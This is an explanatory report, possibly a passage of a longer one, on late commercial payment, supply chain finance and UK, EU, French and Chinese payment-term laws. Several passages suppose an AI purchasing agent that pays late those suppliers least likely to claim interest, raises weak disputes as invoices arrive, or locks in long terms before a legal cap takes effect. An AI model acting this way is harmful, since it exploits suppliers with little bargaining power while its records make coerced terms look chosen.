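A supplier that is short of cash can end up paying its own suppliers late. The 300 businesses interviewed by phone for the Department for Business and Trade's *Late payments research* (2024) saw cash-flow problems as the main cause of late payment. This is weak evidence by itself, because firms have a reason to blame their customers for their own late payments. The published QuickPay study supports the link with payment records. After the government started paying contractors sooner, they paid their own suppliers more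 promptly, and their credit scores improved.

In *Payment Defaults and Interfirm Liquidity Provision*, Boissay and Gropp (2013) found that French firms that lost expected income were more likely to default on payments to their suppliers if they had little access to credit. These firms passed on a sizable part of the shortfall, and the defaults spread from firm to firm until they reached one that could easily raise money. A large buyer with a good credit rating could stop such a chain, but it starts one when it delays payment to protect its own cash.

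Bankruptcy can spread from customers to suppliers in a similar way. In *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*, Jacobson and von Schedvin (2015) studied Swedish suppliers whose customers had gone bankrupt. The more a supplier lost on unpaid invoices, the more likely it was to go bankrupt too. Part of the effect came from losing the customer's future orders, which the supplier would have lost even if the customer had always paid in advance.

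Their study is about customers that never paid, and longer terms increase how much a supplier can lose that way. On 30-day terms, the supplier in the £1.2 million example has about £99,000 outstanding with its buyer at any time, compared with £296,000 on 90-day terms. If the buyer fails, the supplier stands to lose three times as much, which in the manufacturer's case is almost five years' profit. The cost formula leaves this risk out unless the supplier's cost of funds includes it. A supplier can buy insurance against the risk, but when a buyer's finances are getting worse, cover is harder to get and the buyer is more likely to ask for longer terms.

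### Do suppliers get the money back through higher prices?

A defender of long payment terms could argue that suppliers know when they will be paid and set their prices accordingly. If the higher price covers the cost of waiting, the buyer has in effect borrowed from the supplier on terms both accepted, and there is no harm to prevent.

Amberg and colleagues found that some suppliers charge for waiting to be paid. In the London Economics survey, 11% of businesses had raised prices because of late payment. The study classes 28% of businesses as affected, including all of those that raised prices, so at least about three-fifths of affected businesses did not raise them.

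The survey also didn't establish whether the price increase covered the cost of being paid later, or which customers paid it. A supplier that raises its list prices also charges more to customers who pay on time. If its largest customer refuses the increase, the smaller customers end up financing that customer's long payment terms.

The American studies don't settle whether prices compensate contractors for waiting to be paid. Cunha and Marion's theory predicts that firms will bid lower if they expect to be paid sooner, but their study counted contracts and did not examine bid prices. QuickPay's effect on jobs doesn't prove that prices had failed to compensate contractors, because a contractor might have charged enough to make up for the wait and still lacked the cash to hire until the government paid.

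The argument that suppliers can charge more to make up for waiting is more convincing for long terms than for late payment. A supplier can include the cost of 90-day terms in its quotation, but it can only guess whether a customer on 30-day terms will pay on day 55. In the survey, 15% of firms had responded by avoiding such customers in the past year, while only 6% had introduced or raised a penalty for overdue invoices. Neither option is realistic for a supplier with one dominant buyer, and the supplier in the Department for Business and Trade's interviews could not even get its quoted terms accepted. Charging more probably protects suppliers with several customers and some bargaining power much better than it protects those most likely to fail.

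Paying sooner can cost a buyer little. Cunha and Marion estimate that paying all $320 billion of the Defense Department's 2017 contracts two weeks earlier would have cost the government about $300 million, or 0.09% of their value. For a supplier whose cost of funds is 40% a year, being paid two weeks earlier is worth about 1.5% of the payment.

### The UK estimates: £11 billion a year and 38 closures a day

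Late payments cost the UK economy almost £11 billion a year and cause 14,000 businesses to close each year, according to a study by Behrens and colleagues at London Economics. The Department for Business and Trade, which has publicized both figures, commissioned the study with the Office of the Small Business Commissioner, a public body that helps small firms in payment disputes. An earlier study for the Federation of Small Businesses put closures at 50,000 a year.

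The £11 billion is a sum of six costs, with ranges based on 90% confidence intervals:

| Cost | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Business closures | £3.2 billion | £0.4–6.0 billion |
| Staff time spent chasing payment | £2.3 billion | £1.6–3.1 billion |
| Lost investment | £1.7 billion | £0.9–2.8 billion |
| Legal costs | £1.2 billion | £0.6–2.1 billion |
| Invoice finance | £1.2 billion | £0.6–1.9 billion |
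| Debt collection | £1.1 billion | £0.6–1.8 billion |
| Total | £10.7 billion | £4.7–17.6 billion |

All but the first come from scaling up firms' survey answers. For staff time, the researchers multiplied an estimated 133 million hours by a labor cost of £16.92 an hour. They also used company accounts to test for an effect on investment and found nothing statistically significant, so the £1.7 billion rests on the firms' answers.

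The total leaves out the benefits of late payment to others. Customers that pay late hold about £26 billion of their suppliers' money at any time, some of which they may invest, and rivals take over some of the sales of firms that close. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge both points, and that the total also excludes harms such as the effect on owners' mental health. They exclude interest on bank loans because it only moves money from one business to another, but they include the full cost of invoice finance, part of which is also interest. The £11 billion is therefore a rough estimate of costs to suppliers and their lenders' customers, not a measure of how much richer the country would be if everyone paid on time.

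The closure figure comes from a comparison of 300 small and medium-sized firms. The researchers matched 143 firms that began to report late payment as a big problem in 2016 or 2017 with 157 that did not, using size, industry, region, age, growth and the owners' expectations. By the end of 2019, 20% of the first group had closed, compared with 7% of the second. The researchers divided the difference (14 percentage points, calculated before rounding) by four years and applied the result to all the UK firms of each size that reported late payment as a big problem in 2023.

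This gives 14,468 closures a year, with a 90% range from 1,968 to 26,914. About 96% of the estimated closures are of firms with fewer than ten employees, but the study included only 84 such firms. Among those 84, roughly nine closed in one group (21%) and three in the other (7%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

How the researchers chose the groups may also have inflated the gap. They removed firms from the first group that later reported that late payment was no longer a big problem. Only a firm that is still in business can report that, so this removed survivors and raised the group's closure rate. They also removed firms from the second group that later developed a big problem, which tends to narrow the gap. As a check, they repeated the analysis without any firm that had answered the survey after 2017. The gap shrank to 9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

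Even a precise estimate would not establish that late payment caused the closures. A delay that a healthy firm barely notices is a big problem for one already running out of money, so a firm's answer to the survey question may partly reflect how weak it was. The matching did not include cash reserves, debt or profits. A firm might also have late-paying customers because its whole industry is in trouble. QuickPay is much better evidence of cause and effect because a government decision changed the payment date, but Barrot and Nanda studied employment, not closures.

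The earlier example of an agent that lengthens terms for 1,000 suppliers assumed that their yearly risk of failure would rise by five percentage points. As a rough check, the UK closure estimate works out at about 3.5 points a year, or 35 more failures per 1,000 firms, with a range from about 5 to 65. This estimate applies only to firms that called late payment a big problem, and many suppliers on 90-day terms would not describe it that way.

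## Does supply chain finance remove the harm?

In supply chain finance, a bank pays the supplier early at a discount and collects the full invoice from the buyer later. The buyer can keep its cash for 90 days while the supplier gets most of its money within a week or two. *Supply-Chain Finance* (Amberg, Jacobson and Qi, 2024) cites an industry estimate that worldwide volume rose from $330 billion in 2015 to $2.35 trillion in 2023. It also notes that the great majority of these programs come with longer payment terms, and the supplier pays the bank's discount.

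### How an invoice moves through a program

The buyer sets up the program with a bank and promises to pay every approved invoice in full by its due date. After each delivery, the supplier sends an invoice, and the buyer checks the goods and approves the invoice. The bank then buys the invoice for less than its face value, and the buyer pays the bank the full amount on the due date. In the Swedish bank's programs that Amberg and colleagues studied, suppliers got their money about seven days after invoicing, and the buyer's approval took most of that time.

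The bank calculates its discount like this:

discount = invoice amount × days left until the due date ÷ 365 × yearly rate

At a rate of 6%, a supplier pays about £1,315 to receive the money for a £100,000 invoice 80 days early. The rate reflects the buyer's credit rating, because once the buyer has approved the invoice and promised to pay, the bank loses money only if the buyer fails. A small supplier can therefore borrow at nearly a large company's rate.

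In ordinary factoring, the supplier sells its invoices without involving the buyer, so the factor has to check both firms' finances and allow for the chance that the buyer will dispute the goods. That usually makes factoring more expensive than supply chain finance, but a supplier can use it before the buyer has approved the invoice, and with customers that have no supply chain finance program.

A buyer can also use dynamic discounting, in which it pays early from its own cash in return for a discount that grows the earlier it pays. The supplier does not need a bank's approval, but the buyer's cash balance falls.

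### The break-even term

Suppose the supplier in the £1.2 million example joins a program in which a bank pays it on day 10 and charges 6%. The supplier still has to finance the first ten days at its own rate of 15%, which costs £4,900 a year, and then pays the bank's 6% for the rest of the term.

| Payment term | Supplier's yearly financing cost without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
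| 30 days | £14,800 | £8,900 |
| 60 days | £29,600 | £14,800 |
| 90 days | £44,400 | £20,700 |

If the terms stay at 30 days, the supplier saves £5,900 a year. If the buyer moves to 90 days at the same time, the supplier is £5,900 a year worse off than before, although it gets its money 20 days sooner. The break-even term is the one at which the program costs as much as the old 30-day terms did:

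10 × 15% + (term − 10) × 6% = 30 × 15%

A supplier that can borrow at 15% breaks even when the new terms are 60 days. On 90-day terms, the bank charges 6% a year for 80 days, but the supplier gets its money only 20 days earlier than under the old contract, so it effectively pays 24% a year for those 20 days. A firm that can borrow at 15% loses from this, but a firm whose cost of funds is 40%, the figure that Barrot and Nanda's model implied for American contractors, still gains.

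The break-even term therefore varies widely between suppliers. For a supplier whose cost of funds is 40%, it is about 143 days. For one that can borrow at 6.18%, the average UK rate for smaller businesses, it is about 31 days, so almost any extension leaves it worse off. Amberg and colleagues give the example of a buyer that moves from paying within 40 days to paying in 90, with the bank paying the supplier on day 10. The supplier pays for 80 days of finance to get its money 30 days sooner than before, so it gains only if its own cost of funds is more than about 2.7 times the bank's rate.

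If the buyer would have imposed 90-day terms anyway, the program removes £23,700 of the £29,600 yearly cost, or four-fifths. It also makes a fair bargain possible, because the extension is worth £9,900 a year to the buyer and now costs the supplier only £5,900. Both would gain from a price rise of between 0.5% and 0.8%. Together they would do slightly better by using the program and keeping 30-day terms, because the bank charges 6% to finance an extension that saves the buyer only 5%.

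### Fees, slow approval and lost access

Small changes can quickly shorten the break-even term. If the platform charges a fee of 0.2% of each invoice, the supplier pays £2,400 a year and the break-even term falls from 60 days to 48. If instead the buyer takes until day 20 to approve invoices, it falls to 45. A general rise in interest rates also shortens the term, since the bank's rate moves with the market. If the bank's rate and the supplier's own rate both rise by two percentage points, the break-even term is less than 53 days.

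This arithmetic is based on steady sales. In *The price of reverse factoring*, Van der Vliet, Reindorp and Fransoo (2015) simulated a supplier that holds stock and faces uncertain demand. They found that longer terms raise its financing cost nonlinearly, and by more than the cost of carrying the extra unpaid invoices. The extension a supplier can absorb depends on its demand uncertainty and cost structure, so for a firm with erratic orders, the 60 days is best treated as an upper limit.

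The bank can also stop funding the program. In FreightWaves' *How changes in supply chain finance disclosure could impact shippers*, the analyst Josephson points out that banks have not committed to keep providing this money and may cut back when credit tightens or a buyer's rating falls. If the bank stopped, the supplier on 90-day terms would wait 80 days longer for each payment, which would tie up another £263,000. The small manufacturer that sells only to this buyer would receive nothing for those 80 days while it faced about £250,000 in bills. On 30-day terms, losing the program would tie up only £66,000.

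### Who gains, according to the models

*A Supply Chain Theory of Factoring and Reverse Factoring* (Kouvelis and Xu, 2021) compares supply chain finance with ordinary factoring in a model of a retailer and a supplier. In the model, a well-designed supply chain finance program can always increase the retailer's profit. But if the retailer also lengthens its payment terms aggressively, the supplier may end up no better off than with the factoring it could already get. The retailer does best by offering the program only to suppliers whose credit ratings are low to medium but above a certain threshold. The retailer can also profit from the program without lengthening its payment terms.

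Tunca and Zhu (2018), in *Buyer Intermediation in Supplier Finance*, combined a model with data from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. JD.com's program differs from the one described above. The retailer guarantees its suppliers' bank loans, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, so it has to repay the bank if a supplier defaults. Tunca and Zhu found that the guarantee lowered interest rates and increased suppliers' borrowing, and that retailers' orders were filled more completely. They predicted profit gains of more than 10% each for the suppliers and the retailer.

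Wholesale prices also fell, so the suppliers passed on part of their savings. The profit figures come from the model's comparison with what would have happened without the program, so they are weaker evidence than an observed change in suppliers' accounts.

### What happened to suppliers that joined

Amberg and colleagues matched 652 European suppliers that joined the Swedish bank's programs with similar firms in the same country and industry that never did. The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous five years. After joining, suppliers' sales grew by about 12% relative to the comparison firms, employment by 9% and fixed assets by 16%.

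Employment rose by about 17% among the third of suppliers most likely to have trouble borrowing. It did not rise significantly among the third least likely to, which mostly let their cash build up. The buyer's share of the average supplier's sales fell from 20% to 16%, so the growth came mainly from other customers. The employment gains fit the QuickPay results, in which earlier payment also led to more jobs.

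The comparison covers everything suppliers got under the program, including any longer payment terms. It can't show how much of an extension they could have tolerated, because the bank's data begin only when each program starts. Profit margins didn't change, but the study measured profit before interest, so it may miss the bank's discount where a supplier recorded it as a finance cost. The bank reported that few suppliers refuse an invitation, but Amberg and colleagues note that some may join because an important customer pressures them, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that suppliers like the terms.

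These firms also averaged 302 employees and €172.5 million in sales, so they were not very small. *The Impact of Reverse Factoring on MSMEs* (Figal Garone, Luca and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller firms on a Mexican platform, all with yearly sales below about $13.5 million. A firm's sales rose by roughly 27% after it started using supply chain finance, mostly because it took on more customers. The effect was strongest in the first three quarters, and firms that used the finance in fewer than three quarters had no significant gain.

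Only 151 of the 11,402 firms used supply chain finance, and a third of those used it in just one quarter. A firm that expects new orders has more reason to sell its invoices, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. Sales trends before adoption looked similar, but with so few users, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### Do the terms get longer?

Figal Garone and colleagues also used a survey of firms on two other Mexican platforms. Of 443 users, 84% said joining had not changed their payment terms. For the other 69, average terms lengthened from about 45 days to 65, and the percentage increase was larger for firms with fewer than ten employees. About 61% of users said they paid a lower interest rate than they could get elsewhere.

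These results are much milder than those from larger international programs. Chuk, Lourie and Yoo (2024), as cited by Figal Garone and colleagues, found that payment periods grew by about 70% when buyers in 26 countries adopted supply chain finance, although suppliers that used it still collected their money sooner. The Mexican survey had a response rate of about 5% and asked mostly firms already registered on a platform. A buyer could also have lengthened its terms well before inviting a supplier to join, and the supplier would then correctly report no change.

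*Empirical Evidence About Payment Term Extensions in the Reverse Factoring Context* (Wuttke, 2025) found evidence of three motives for lengthening payment terms: financing cost, fairness and a wish to standardize terms. Standardization is a particular risk for suppliers with unusually short terms, because their terms would lengthen the most.

### Small suppliers often can't join

The Swedish bank had no strict size limit, but a supplier usually had to be at least medium-sized by the EU definition (about 50 employees or more). The reason was cost rather than credit risk, because adding a supplier takes a fixed amount of work and the bank needs enough invoices to cover it. If the bank keeps a margin of one percentage point and provides 80 days of finance, the supplier with £1.2 million in sales brings in about £2,600 a year, and one with £50,000 brings in £110.

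Ballowe and Leuschner's *The Growing Impact of Supply Chain Finance* reports that small firms and suppliers with little sales history often don't qualify for supply chain finance at first, and that a small supplier may discover this only after spending heavily to win the customer. ICC Academy's *Why SMEs are the missing link* (2026) also describes small firms' access as severely limited. Access may be improving, since Ballowe and Leuschner report that large companies opened their programs to more suppliers in 2025.

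If a buyer moves all its suppliers to 90-day terms and only the larger ones get financing, a supplier that the bank turns away bears the full £29,600 cost. Studies of firms that joined a program can't measure this harm. If the buyer has thousands of small suppliers, the total harm could easily outweigh the gains to the suppliers that joined.

### Carillion, Greensill and First Brands

Three large failures have shaped opinion about supply chain finance, but it played a different part in each.

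Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. A House of Commons inquiry found that its standard terms were 120 days, but suppliers could be paid after 45 days if they accepted a discount. A subcontractor that used to be paid in full on day 45 would have had to pay for 75 days of finance to get its money on the same day. The credit rating agency Moody's estimated that up to £498 million that Carillion reported as owed to "other creditors" was really owed to banks under this early payment program.

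Supply chain finance didn't cause Carillion's collapse by itself. The company also had ordinary bank loans and bonds, a large pension deficit and several badly loss-making contracts. Supply chain finance gave it more cash and made its debts look smaller while those contracts lost money. When Carillion failed, it owed around £2 billion to some 30,000 suppliers and other short-term creditors. Suppliers that had already sold their invoices had been paid for them, while those still waiting had to claim as unsecured creditors.

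Suppliers can lose access to early payment when the financier fails, even if the buyer is healthy, as happened with Greensill Capital. The firm financed genuine supplier invoices for large companies, but it also lent to businesses such as the steel group GFG Alliance against sales they only expected to make. No approved invoice backed those loans, and no supplier was waiting to be paid. In March 2021, Greensill lost its credit insurance, Credit Suisse froze about $10 billion of investment funds that had bought its assets, and the firm entered insolvency. A supplier with a healthy customer still had a valid invoice, but it had to wait until the due date to be paid unless the customer found another financier.

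First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $10 billion of liabilities. According to its filings, it had roughly $800 million of supply chain finance, compared with about $6 billion of conventional debt and $2.3 billion raised by selling invoices it had issued to customers. Investigators looked into whether it had sold some of those invoices more than once, but that concerns its own factoring, not the finance for its suppliers. Suppliers were covered for invoices that the financiers had already paid, but any invoice they had not sold became a claim in the bankruptcy.

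Ballowe and Leuschner cite Greensill and First Brands as evidence that lenders risk fraud when they don't monitor what they finance. Their definition of supply chain finance also covers factoring and loans against inventory, so the warning applies less directly to invoices that a financially sound buyer has approved. For suppliers, the more common danger is that legitimate funding stops after buyers have lengthened their payment terms.

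### What firms now have to disclose

Accounting rules let Carillion combine money it owed to banks with money it owed to others in its accounts. According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues ASU Requiring Enhanced Disclosures About Supplier Finance Programs*, the American standard-setter issued new rules in September 2022. A buyer must disclose the main terms of its supplier finance program, the amount outstanding, how that amount changed over the year and where it appears on the balance sheet. The Journal of Accountancy reports that most of these requirements applied to financial years starting after December 15, 2022, and that the requirement to disclose yearly changes took effect a year later.

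Companies can still count the debt as ordinary trade payables under both the American and the international rules. Since 2024, the international rules have required them to disclose the range of due dates for invoices inside the program and for comparable invoices outside it, and how much of the debt suppliers have already been paid for. Comparing the due dates makes a large extension of payment terms easier to spot. The American rules don't require this comparison, and Moody's objected in a letter to the standard-setter that investors would learn that a program existed but not how far it delayed payment.

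The first American disclosures revealed $85 billion of supply chain finance programs, according to *Stop! Disclosure time* (Atkins). *Supplier Financing Agreements and Cash Flows* (Brockbank, Hill and Mutlu, 2024) found that 211 companies identified from these filings had weaker operating cash flow and less spare cash than similar firms. After the disclosures, analysts lowered their cash forecasts for such companies and disagreed more about them. *Working Capital Transparency*, however, found that the disclosures were associated with higher share returns.

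If buyers that are short of cash are the most likely to use these programs, suppliers may depend on finance from the customers most likely to lose it. The evidence for this is only a correlation over two financial years among companies big enough to file accounts with the US regulator.

Ballowe and Leuschner used the disclosures in a 2025 industry study to estimate that 12% of American trade receivables are financed this way, up from an earlier assumption of 5%. Their estimate could be too high if it mainly reflects large companies with programs. None of these studies measures what happened to suppliers, and the rules don't require a buyer to report how many suppliers it offered finance, how many the bank refused or what rate suppliers paid.

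### What a 60-day cap would change

The UK's Commercial Payments Bill proposes a maximum payment term of 60 days between private businesses, which is also the break-even term in the example. Under that cap, a supplier that borrows at 15% and gets its money on day 10, financed at 6%, could no longer lose from an extension, provided it paid no fees and the buyer approved its invoices promptly. A supplier that can borrow at 6.18% would still lose about £5,800 a year if its terms went from 30 days to 60.

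Under a 60-day cap, the buyer would gain less, because moving from 30 days to 60 is worth £4,900 a year to it instead of £9,900. BCR's *The UK's 60-day cap could rewrite the economics of payables finance* predicts that programs will compete more on fast approval, low rates and the range of suppliers they admit. BCR publishes research for the industry and has an interest in its future, but the reasoning is sound. A supplier paid on day 5 under 60-day terms gets its money 55 days early, but if approval takes three weeks, it gets the money at most 39 days early. The cap would also reduce the damage from a withdrawn program, because the supplier would wait another 50 days for payment instead of 80.

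Amberg and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider exempting supply chain finance from caps on payment terms, since it lets buyers keep long terms while suppliers get paid quickly. Their results support this for medium-sized suppliers that struggle to borrow. For smaller ones, an exemption would be risky unless it applied only to invoices the bank had paid. Otherwise, a buyer could offer every supplier a program, keep 120-day terms, and make the suppliers the bank rejected wait the full 120 days.

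Buyers may also turn to post-maturity financing, a newer product that spread from Germany and that Atkins describes in *A new twist in supply chain finance*. Typically the bank pays the supplier on the normal due date and the buyer repays the bank later. Under a cap, the supplier could get the full amount on day 60, while the buyer kept its cash until day 120 and paid for the extra 60 days. That would be much fairer to the supplier. But it closely resembles a bank loan. Atkins reports that some providers advise companies not to use it too much, and that it depends on keeping its favorable accounting treatment.

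### What an agent can fix by enrolling a supplier

Pactum is giving some customers early access to an agent that enrolls suppliers in the buyer's supply chain finance program. In Pactum's illustration, the agent offers a supplier payment after 120 days or early payment on day 10, and the supplier picks day 10. If the supplier in the £1.2 million example made the same choice, its yearly financing cost would rise from £14,800 to £26,600. The buyer would gain £296,000 in cash, and the agent's records would show that the supplier chose to be paid in ten days.

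An agent could also offer the program and leave the terms at 30 days, which saves this supplier £5,900 a year and costs the buyer little beyond running the program. It could speed up approvals, which is worth about £300 a year to the supplier for each day saved. If the terms do change, the agent could delay the change until the bank has accepted the supplier, and add a contract clause that restores the old terms if the funding ends.

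The agent doesn't control which suppliers the bank accepts, what rate it charges or how long it keeps lending. If the bank turns a supplier down, the agent can only leave the payment terms unchanged or, if its instructions allow, pay early from the buyer's own cash.

The agent also doesn't know the supplier's cost of funds, which determines whether the program helps. It could solve this by letting the supplier choose between the current price on 30-day terms and a price 0.7% higher on 90-day terms with early payment through the bank. The supplier in the example would gain about £2,500 a year from the 90-day offer and the buyer about £1,500, while a supplier with cheap credit could keep the 30-day terms. This works only if the supplier believes it can keep the old terms without losing the customer.

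## What do late-payment laws require, and do they work?

Governments have three main tools against slow payment, which can sometimes help suppliers with little bargaining power. Interest on overdue debts makes paying late more expensive, but it doesn't prevent long payment terms. Caps limit the terms that firms can agree. Public enforcement lets an official investigate and fine a buyer whose suppliers are afraid to sue.

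### The UK's 1998 Act

The Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998 gives suppliers a right to statutory interest on overdue commercial debts, at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. A supplier can also claim a fixed sum of £40, £70 or £100, depending on the size of the debt. If the contract sets no payment date, the buyer has 30 days to pay.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can avoid much of this, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *What the UK's tough new rules on late payment mean*. The contract can set a lower interest rate if the supplier still has a "substantial" remedy, and a payment term of more than 60 days unless that is "grossly unfair". Some large customers have imposed terms of 90 or even 120 days, and suppliers rarely challenge them. The Department for Business and Trade attributes this partly to the wording. A supplier can't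 know in advance what a court would consider grossly unfair, and would have to risk paying legal costs and losing the customer to find out.

Small UK firms get paid much sooner than they used to. The average wait fell from 81 days in 2010 to 32 in 2021, according to invoice data from the software company Sage, which the Department cites. But according to the research, this is largely due to technology such as digital invoicing. In 2020, customers still paid 40% of invoices after the agreed date.

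### When it pays to pay late

A buyer that pays late saves its own cost of funds and risks having to pay statutory interest. If it can borrow at 5%, it comes out ahead as long as

share of suppliers that claim interest < 5 ÷ (8 + base rate)

The Bank of England cut its base rate to 3.75% in December 2025. At that level, statutory interest is 11.75% a year, and paying late is profitable if fewer than about 43% of suppliers claim it. This threshold isn't very sensitive to the base rate. It would be 39% if the rate were one percentage point higher and 47% if it were one point lower.

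In the £1.2 million example, delaying payment of a £100,000 invoice for an extra 30 days is worth £411 to the buyer. A supplier that makes a claim can get £966 in interest plus the £100 fixed sum. If one in five suppliers claims, each delay costs the buyer an average of £213, leaving a net gain of £198.

The fixed sum matters much more for small invoices. A buyer gains about £4 by paying a £1,000 invoice 30 days late but would owe about £80 if the supplier claimed, so the buyer loses money on such invoices if more than about 5% of suppliers claim. However, a supplier may not think £80 is worth an argument with a customer.

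The Department says that suppliers rarely charge or collect statutory interest, largely because they don't want to put future orders at risk. It gives the share of micro businesses that would not formally pursue late payment as 19% in one place and 81% in another. The two add up to 100%, so one is probably the share that would pursue it. Even if 81% would, they could demand the money owed without asking for interest. In the London Economics survey, only 6% of businesses had introduced or raised a penalty for overdue invoices, which is at most about a fifth of those affected by late payment. None of these figures measures interest claims directly, but together they suggest a share well below 43%.

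A lower contract rate makes late payment even more attractive to the buyer. If the contract sets interest at four percentage points above the base rate, about 65% of suppliers would have to claim it before the buyer lost money. At one point above, the interest would cost less than the buyer's bank loan, so the buyer would gain even if every supplier claimed. A court might rule that such a low rate is not a substantial remedy, but only if a supplier sued.

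A purchasing agent could also gain more by recording which suppliers claim interest, then paying those on time and the others late. The 43% threshold would then apply to each supplier's own chance of claiming rather than the average, and the suppliers most afraid of losing the customer would wait longest to be paid. The agent would still be taking some risk, because a supplier in England generally has six years to bring a claim and can wait until it no longer needs the customer.

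Even a successful claim doesn't always make up for the delay. A supplier with a 15% cost of funds loses £1,233 on the £100,000 invoice and gets back £1,066.

### What the Commercial Payments Bill would change

The Commercial Payments Bill would remove both exceptions that large buyers rely on. The government introduced it in the House of Lords in May 2026. Peers completed the committee stage on July 21 without changing its limits on payment terms, according to BCIS's *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026). *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026) reported that the Bill had finished its report stage on September 15 and was due for third reading on October 20. After that, it goes to the House of Commons. In a November 13 column, *Stop being your customer's bank* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the Small Business Commissioner, Emma Jones, still called the 60-day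 cap a proposal.

Payment terms longer than 60 days between private firms would be void, and public authorities would have to pay within 30 days. The parties could not use a side agreement to avoid the cap, according to a July 2026 memorandum from the Department for Business and Trade. The government had planned to lower the cap to 45 days after five years but has dropped that plan for now. Most payments are already within the limit. From 2018 to 2023, between 12% and 14% of large firms' invoices took more than 60 days to be paid.

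The cap would not apply when the buyer is the smaller firm, so a corner shop could still take 90 days to pay a large wholesaler. Two large firms could also agree longer terms. The government plans a further exemption for some imports and exports, after retailers argued that they need time to ship goods from Asia and get them into stores. A buyer that relies on an exemption has to say so in a written contract, as Macfarlanes' *Paid in 60 days* explains.

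The Bill also limits when the 60 days can start, because a buyer could otherwise delay the start date. Crowell & Moring's *UK bill would transform commercial payments terms* lists four permitted starting events, including the supplier performing its side of the contract. A buyer could still count from the end of the month, but only if payment fell due within 60 days of the permitted start.

Checking the goods can delay payment further. If the contract makes payment depend on acceptance tests, the buyer would normally have 30 days from delivery to complete them. If the 60 days began only after the tests, a supplier could still wait 90 days under a lawful contract. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Lord Holmes proposed an amendment to stop buyers from lengthening these checks when replacing an existing contract.

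The government's overview, *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), says the new rules will not apply retrospectively. Travers Smith expects the cap no earlier than 2027, followed by a transition period. A buyer could therefore sign long-term contracts with 90-day payment terms before the cap takes effect. An AI purchasing agent could do this with thousands of suppliers in weeks, which human negotiators would struggle to do.

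The Bill would stop contracts from excluding or lowering statutory interest, but suppliers might still have to claim it, and many probably wouldn't. The Department's 2025 plan was for late payers to add the interest automatically. Lord Holmes proposed an amendment that would require buyers to pay it within five working days of paying the invoice.

A buyer would have to raise any dispute at least eight days before payment is due, or owe the supplier £40 or 1% of the disputed amount, whichever is higher. A buyer that borrows at 5% a year would have to delay payment by 73 days to save 1% of an invoice, so most last-minute disputes would lose it money. But it could raise a weak dispute on the day the invoice arrives and owe nothing extra. An agent that reads every invoice on arrival could easily meet the deadline. The Department accepts that a dispute deadline cannot prevent all frivolous disputes.

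A firm with fewer than 50 staff could take a dispute with a larger customer to the Small Business Commissioner's adjudication scheme, which would make binding interim decisions. Larger firms would pay most of the costs, so the small firm would risk little money. Adjudication already exists in construction, where the Department's evidence suggests it isn't cost-effective for claims below about £30,000. Construction firms also avoid it because they worry about losing future work from the client, and the new scheme would not remove that worry.

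The Commissioner could investigate persistent late payers without waiting for a complaint, order them to change their contracts and fine them up to 1% of yearly UK turnover. Travers Smith notes that, after an investigation, the Commissioner could not order a firm to pay suppliers what it owed them, so suppliers would still have to claim the money.

**Payments through intermediaries.** Some buyers pay a marketplace or other platform, which passes the money on to the supplier. The buyer can then pay on day 60 while the supplier waits longer. Lord Fox proposed in committee, and again for the report stage, that payment should count only when the supplier receives it and that the intermediary should have seven days to pass it on. The clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments on Report* (2026), would apply whether the intermediary acts for the buyer, the supplier or neither,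 so it would cover an AI purchasing platform that holds its customers' money.

### The EU, France and China

The table compares the main rules for payments between private firms.

| | Longest term firms can agree | Interest on late payment | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1998 Act | 60 days, or longer if not "grossly unfair" | Base rate + 8 points, or a lower "substantial" contract rate | No fines |
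| UK, Commercial Payments Bill | 60 days, with exemptions | Base rate + 8 points | Fines up to 1% of UK turnover |
| EU, 2011 directive | 60 days, or longer if not "grossly unfair" | European Central Bank rate + 8 points, unless agreed otherwise | Left to each country |
| France | 60 days from invoice, or 45 days and the end of the month | Contract rate, with a legal minimum | Fines up to €2 million, doubled for a repeat offense |
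| China, 2025 rules | 60 days when a large firm pays a small or medium-sized one | Contract rate, with a legal minimum, or 0.05% a day if none is set | Official complaints and public credit records |

The EU's rules, set out in a 2011 directive, resemble the 1998 Act because the UK amended the Act to comply with them. In September 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would have capped all commercial payment terms at 30 days, made interest on late payments automatic, and required each country to have an enforcement authority. In April 2024, the European Parliament voted for a softer version that allowed up to 60 days by agreement and up to 120 for seasonal or slow-selling goods. The proposal then stalled among national governments, so the directive stayed in force.

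France has had a general cap on payment terms since 2009, but the end-of-month option allows longer terms than the cap suggests. An invoice dated March 1 can fall due on May 15, 75 days later. Enforcement is stronger, because the competition and consumer authority can inspect a company's payments and fine it without waiting for a supplier to sue, and it publishes the fines.

China's State Council revised its rules on payments to small and medium-sized firms in 2025, effective June 1. A large firm must now pay them within 60 days of delivery and can't make them wait until its own customer has paid. If the contract sets no rate, late payments accrue interest at 0.05% a day, or about 18% a year. At that rate, a buyer with a 5% cost of funds would lose money by paying late if more than about 27% of suppliers claimed the interest. But the contract can set a rate as low as the benchmark for one-year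 bank loans. Creditworthy companies borrow at close to that rate, so paying late would cost them little more than a bank loan.

In 1996 the UK banned most "pay when paid" clauses in construction, which make suppliers wait until the contractor has been paid, but the Department reports that larger contractors still follow the practice.

### What happened when France capped truckers' payment terms

Two studies examined caps that shortened terms for small suppliers, and their results point in different directions.

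In *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics* (2016), Barrot studied a French law that, from January 2006, limited trucking companies' payment terms to 30 days. He compared the change in trucking firms' default rate after the law with the change among firms the law did not cover.

The probability that a trucking firm would default fell by 25%. If four firms in a hundred had been defaulting each year, for example, the law would have prevented one of those defaults. The effect lasted and came mainly from firms that were short of cash. A drop in profits did not cancel it out, as it might have if customers had demanded much lower prices in return for paying sooner. More small firms also entered the industry, which makes sense if long payment terms had kept out people who couldn't afford to wait for their money.

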